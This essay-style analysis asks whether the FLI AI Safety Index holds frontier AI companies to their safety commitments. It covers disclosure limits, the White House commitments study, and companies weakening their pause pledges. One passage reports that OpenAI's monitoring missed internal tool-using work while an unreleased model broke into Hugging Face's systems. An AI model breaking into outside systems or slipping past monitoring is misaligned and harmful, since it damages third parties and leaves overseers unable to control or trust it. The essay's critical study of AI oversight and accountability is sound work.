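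In Summer 2026, FLI wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and it gave the law some of the credit. A company facing a legal deadline has a reason to write a policy even if nobody grades it, though the grades might still influence how good the policy is.

Z.ai, for comparison, signed the same pledge in 2024 and has been in every edition of the Index. FLI urged it in Winter 2025 to publish its full framework, but after two years of grades it still had not done so by Summer 2026, when FLI repeated the recommendation. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not followed the same advice either.

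#### Smaller changes

Meta has made one change that closely matches a specific criticism. In 2024, reviewers noted that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find faults in its models, covered only attacks on privacy. By Summer 2026 the programme also covered catastrophic risks, which FLI listed as progress. The criticism may not have prompted the change, since about eighteen months separate the two reports and Meta could have copied the bounties for model vulnerabilities that Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had.

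Anthropic moved partway towards the outside checks that reviewers had wanted in 2024. By Summer 2026 it had committed to third-party audits of its compliance with its own framework, but one reviewer complained that its safety evaluations had "no independent audit".

On other points the companies have made little progress or regressed. In Winter 2025 and again in Summer 2026, FLI asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable. In 2024 a reviewer wanted larger uplift studies, and Anthropic earned praise in Summer 2025 for running one on biological risks. A year later, no company had run such a study on the flagship model FLI was grading.

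Meta's survey response is the only change that the Index almost certainly caused. FLI advised Meta in Winter 2025 to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Only FLI asks companies to fill in its questionnaire, so there is no other likely explanation, such as the Seoul pledge or SB 53. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received the same advice and ignored it. The Index's clearest effect so far is therefore on what companies tell FLI, and any effect on how they build or test their models is much harder to find.

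## Bengio's claim that evaluations hold companies to their commitments

In his December 2024 comment, which Hardin quotes in full, Bengio called evaluations like the Index "an essential step in holding firms accountable". He also said they can draw attention to good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them.

Bengio is right that evaluations are an essential step, in the sense of a necessary one, because nobody can hold a company to a promise without finding out whether the company kept it. But this is a modest claim, since a necessary step may achieve nothing by itself.

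The stronger claim, that grades make companies keep their promises, holds only if reviewers can see what companies really do, readers can tell from the grades when a company has broken a promise, and that discovery hurts the company's reputation enough to change its behaviour. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before. Bengio did not spell these steps out, but the Index gives companies a reason to improve only if all of them hold.

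### What the graders can see

Reviewers depend on what companies disclose, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cannot check independently. In its Summer 2026 report, FLI calls this a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". FLI also warns that the index may undervalue things that are rarely documented, such as a company's safety culture.

A later disclosure by OpenAI shows what graders can miss. FLI stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other internal work in which its models used tools. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FLI has an indicator for internal monitoring, and reviewers had given OpenAI only a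 D+ in the domain that includes it, so they were not complacent. But they were working from public documents and a questionnaire, and had little chance of finding this gap unless OpenAI told them about it.

The grades therefore partly measure disclosure. This is less of a problem for judging accountability than for judging safety, because a company that makes a public promise but won't show that it kept it has already failed to be accountable.

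### Broken promises and unfinished ones

When Bengio was grading, the most relevant promises were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which all six companies in the first Index had signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards at high risk levels, and conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risk.

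The three companies without a framework in December 2024 had not yet broken this promise, because they still had two months to publish one. Z.ai later clearly broke it by missing the deadline, and according to the Summer 2026 edition, it still had not published a framework.

Even in the safety frameworks domain, a company can gain a little from a commitment it has not kept. The Future of Life Institute reported that companies without a framework got some credit there for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic".

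The Index mostly compares companies' practices with the reviewers' own standard of what is adequate, regardless of what the companies have promised. In 2024, one of the 42 indicators was compliance with public commitments, and a few others touched on the subject.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested promises more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments that 16 AI companies had made to the White House, beginning in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not.

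The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. FLI leaves the protection of model weights out of the Index because companies don't disclose these measures, while Wang and colleagues counted the lack of disclosure against them.

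The two projects finished collecting evidence about a month apart, yet OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments and got a D+ in the Index. Meta scored at least 60% on the commitments and got an F from FLI's panel. Both sets of results can be right because the commitments were often vague, as Wang and colleagues complain, and a company can meet a vague commitment with practices that FLI's reviewers consider far too weak. A company's Index grade is therefore poor evidence of whether it kept its commitments.

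The White House study is better designed for checking promises, since each point corresponds to a particular phrase in the commitments. FLI's advantage is that it repeats its assessments, whereas Wang and colleagues published a single one, which can't show a company quietly weakening a promise over two years.

Companies can also dispute what they promised. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer report appeared in late June, months after the full version of the model came out. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". To resolve such disputes, Wang and colleagues sensibly want commitments to specify what evidence would count as fulfilment. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did.

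### Whether a bad grade hurts

Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in December 2024 that he hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News & World Report rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb. He also thought the grades would strengthen companies' safety teams. Colleagues can see safety researchers as a nuisance for slowing everyone down, but the researchers should get more resources and respect if the company's reputation depends on their work.

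The comparison with universities is weak. Rankings matter to a university because applicants read them and can go elsewhere. For the index to have the same effect, customers, recruits or investors would have to leave an AI company after a bad grade, and FLI has offered no evidence that any have. They would also have little to choose between, since the best-graded company in Summer 2026 got a C+ and the next two got Cs.

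A company with inadequate practices can still benefit from a ranking by advertising that it came first. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute quoted a reviewer who worried about "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

Tegmark's argument about safety teams is more plausible, and Anthropic has described something similar. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had worked as an "internal forcing function". According to the post, the company had to treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and it built better filters against chemical and biological weapons content to comply. It activated that set of safeguards in May 2025.

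So a published standard can give safety staff leverage. But unlike a D+ from FLI, this standard was the company's own rule and could delay a launch if a safeguard was missing.

### The weakened pause commitments

The Summer 2026 edition contains the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the stronger claim. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". If grades kept companies to their word, the effect should have been visible here, because the commitments were in writing, reviewers had been asking for more specific pause conditions since 2024, and the companies included the three with the best grades.

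#### Anthropic

Anthropic's own documents support the finding. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company describes the October 2024 version as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

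The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. One reviewer described the new policy as mere "consideration" of a pause, which understates these promises. However, neither promise applies in a close race where at least one rival lacks strong safety measures, which is when a pledge to stop would matter most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation has arisen, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

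Its main reason is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models are available. The second reason is that a company may need government help to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels.

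These are serious reasons, and no amount of outside pressure would have fixed the problem with the thresholds. But Anthropic already had competitors when it adopted the policy in 2023, and it withdrew the pledge before facing the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals pull ahead. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

There was a small precedent. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says this avoids rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be true. Still, the episode points to a weakness in holding companies to voluntary commitments. The company writes the commitment, so it can respond to a shortfall by changing the wording.

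In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised less about when it will stop but gave outsiders more ways to check its other commitments. Besides commissioning audits of its compliance, it now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy to criticise in public.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI made an earlier, narrower change in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

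Public criticism did not lead OpenAI to change this clause. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it the next day, and FLI's reviewers were still objecting more than a year later. OpenAI's overall score nevertheless rose in the first edition of the index after the company published the clause.

OpenAI then paused some of its work. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

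A company can evidently weaken its pledge and still make a real pause. OpenAI announced the slowdown about six weeks after FLI's grades, but attributed it to the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities, and did not mention the Index. The case is better evidence that written thresholds and frightening incidents affect companies' behavior than that report cards do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it. OpenAI presented this as a tightening, but it is another case of a company revising its rules just as they begin to constrain it.

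#### Google DeepMind and Meta

There is less evidence on the other two companies. The Future of Life Institute reports one reviewer's judgement that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. The institute does not compare the old and new wording. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive shared Anthropic's concern about slowing down alone. The institute gives no reason for Meta's change.

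#### The price of keeping a promise

Cost probably explains much of why companies keep some commitments and drop others. A whistleblowing policy costs little to publish, but a pause is expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A slightly worse grade is a small penalty compared with such expenses.

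Anthropic received no visible penalty for dropping its firmest promise. The 2026 edition criticised the retreat but raised the company's safety frameworks grade and still ranked it first overall. A competitor reading that scorecard would learn that a company can abandon such a promise without losing its rank. It remains possible that companies would have weakened their pledges sooner or further if nobody had been grading them.

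### Grading and the law

Bengio supported legal requirements as well as grading. Four months before the first Index, he wrote an opinion article for Fortune defending SB 1047, the Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. He argued that companies should not be left to grade their own homework, and that legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

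Anthropic made an argument similar to that second one eighteen months later. If a company can't be careful unless its rivals are too, a rule that binds those rivals removes the excuse. Anthropic agrees about the remedy, at least on paper, and writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers.

Bengio has continued to look for incentives stronger than reputation. In a November 2025 Bluesky post, Bengio (2025) wrote that liability insurance for AI developers could be "an excellent market-based incentive" for safety and accountability. An insurer would also have to evaluate each company, but it could charge a careless one more, so a bad assessment would cost the company money even if the public didn't notice. In February 2026, he stressed the importance of independent scientific assessments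 at a session with government ministers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He was referring to assessments of AI's capabilities and risks, not of companies' conduct. There is no sign that he has commented publicly on the Index since December 2024.

Such evaluations would still be needed even with laws in place. California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but a company can publish a weak one, and someone has to point that out. Few groups evaluate companies regularly across many subjects. Of the related projects that the Future of Life Institute lists, SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, and two broader trackers by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had not been updated since September 2025. "Essential" is too strong a word for the Index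 itself, since lawmakers, journalists and academics have all exposed companies' failings without it. The word better describes outside evaluation in general.

Axios wrote in July 2026 that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The companies say they want one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, went further and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A joint pause would need inspectors who can see what is running in a company's data centres, whereas FLI's reviewers have only ever had documents.
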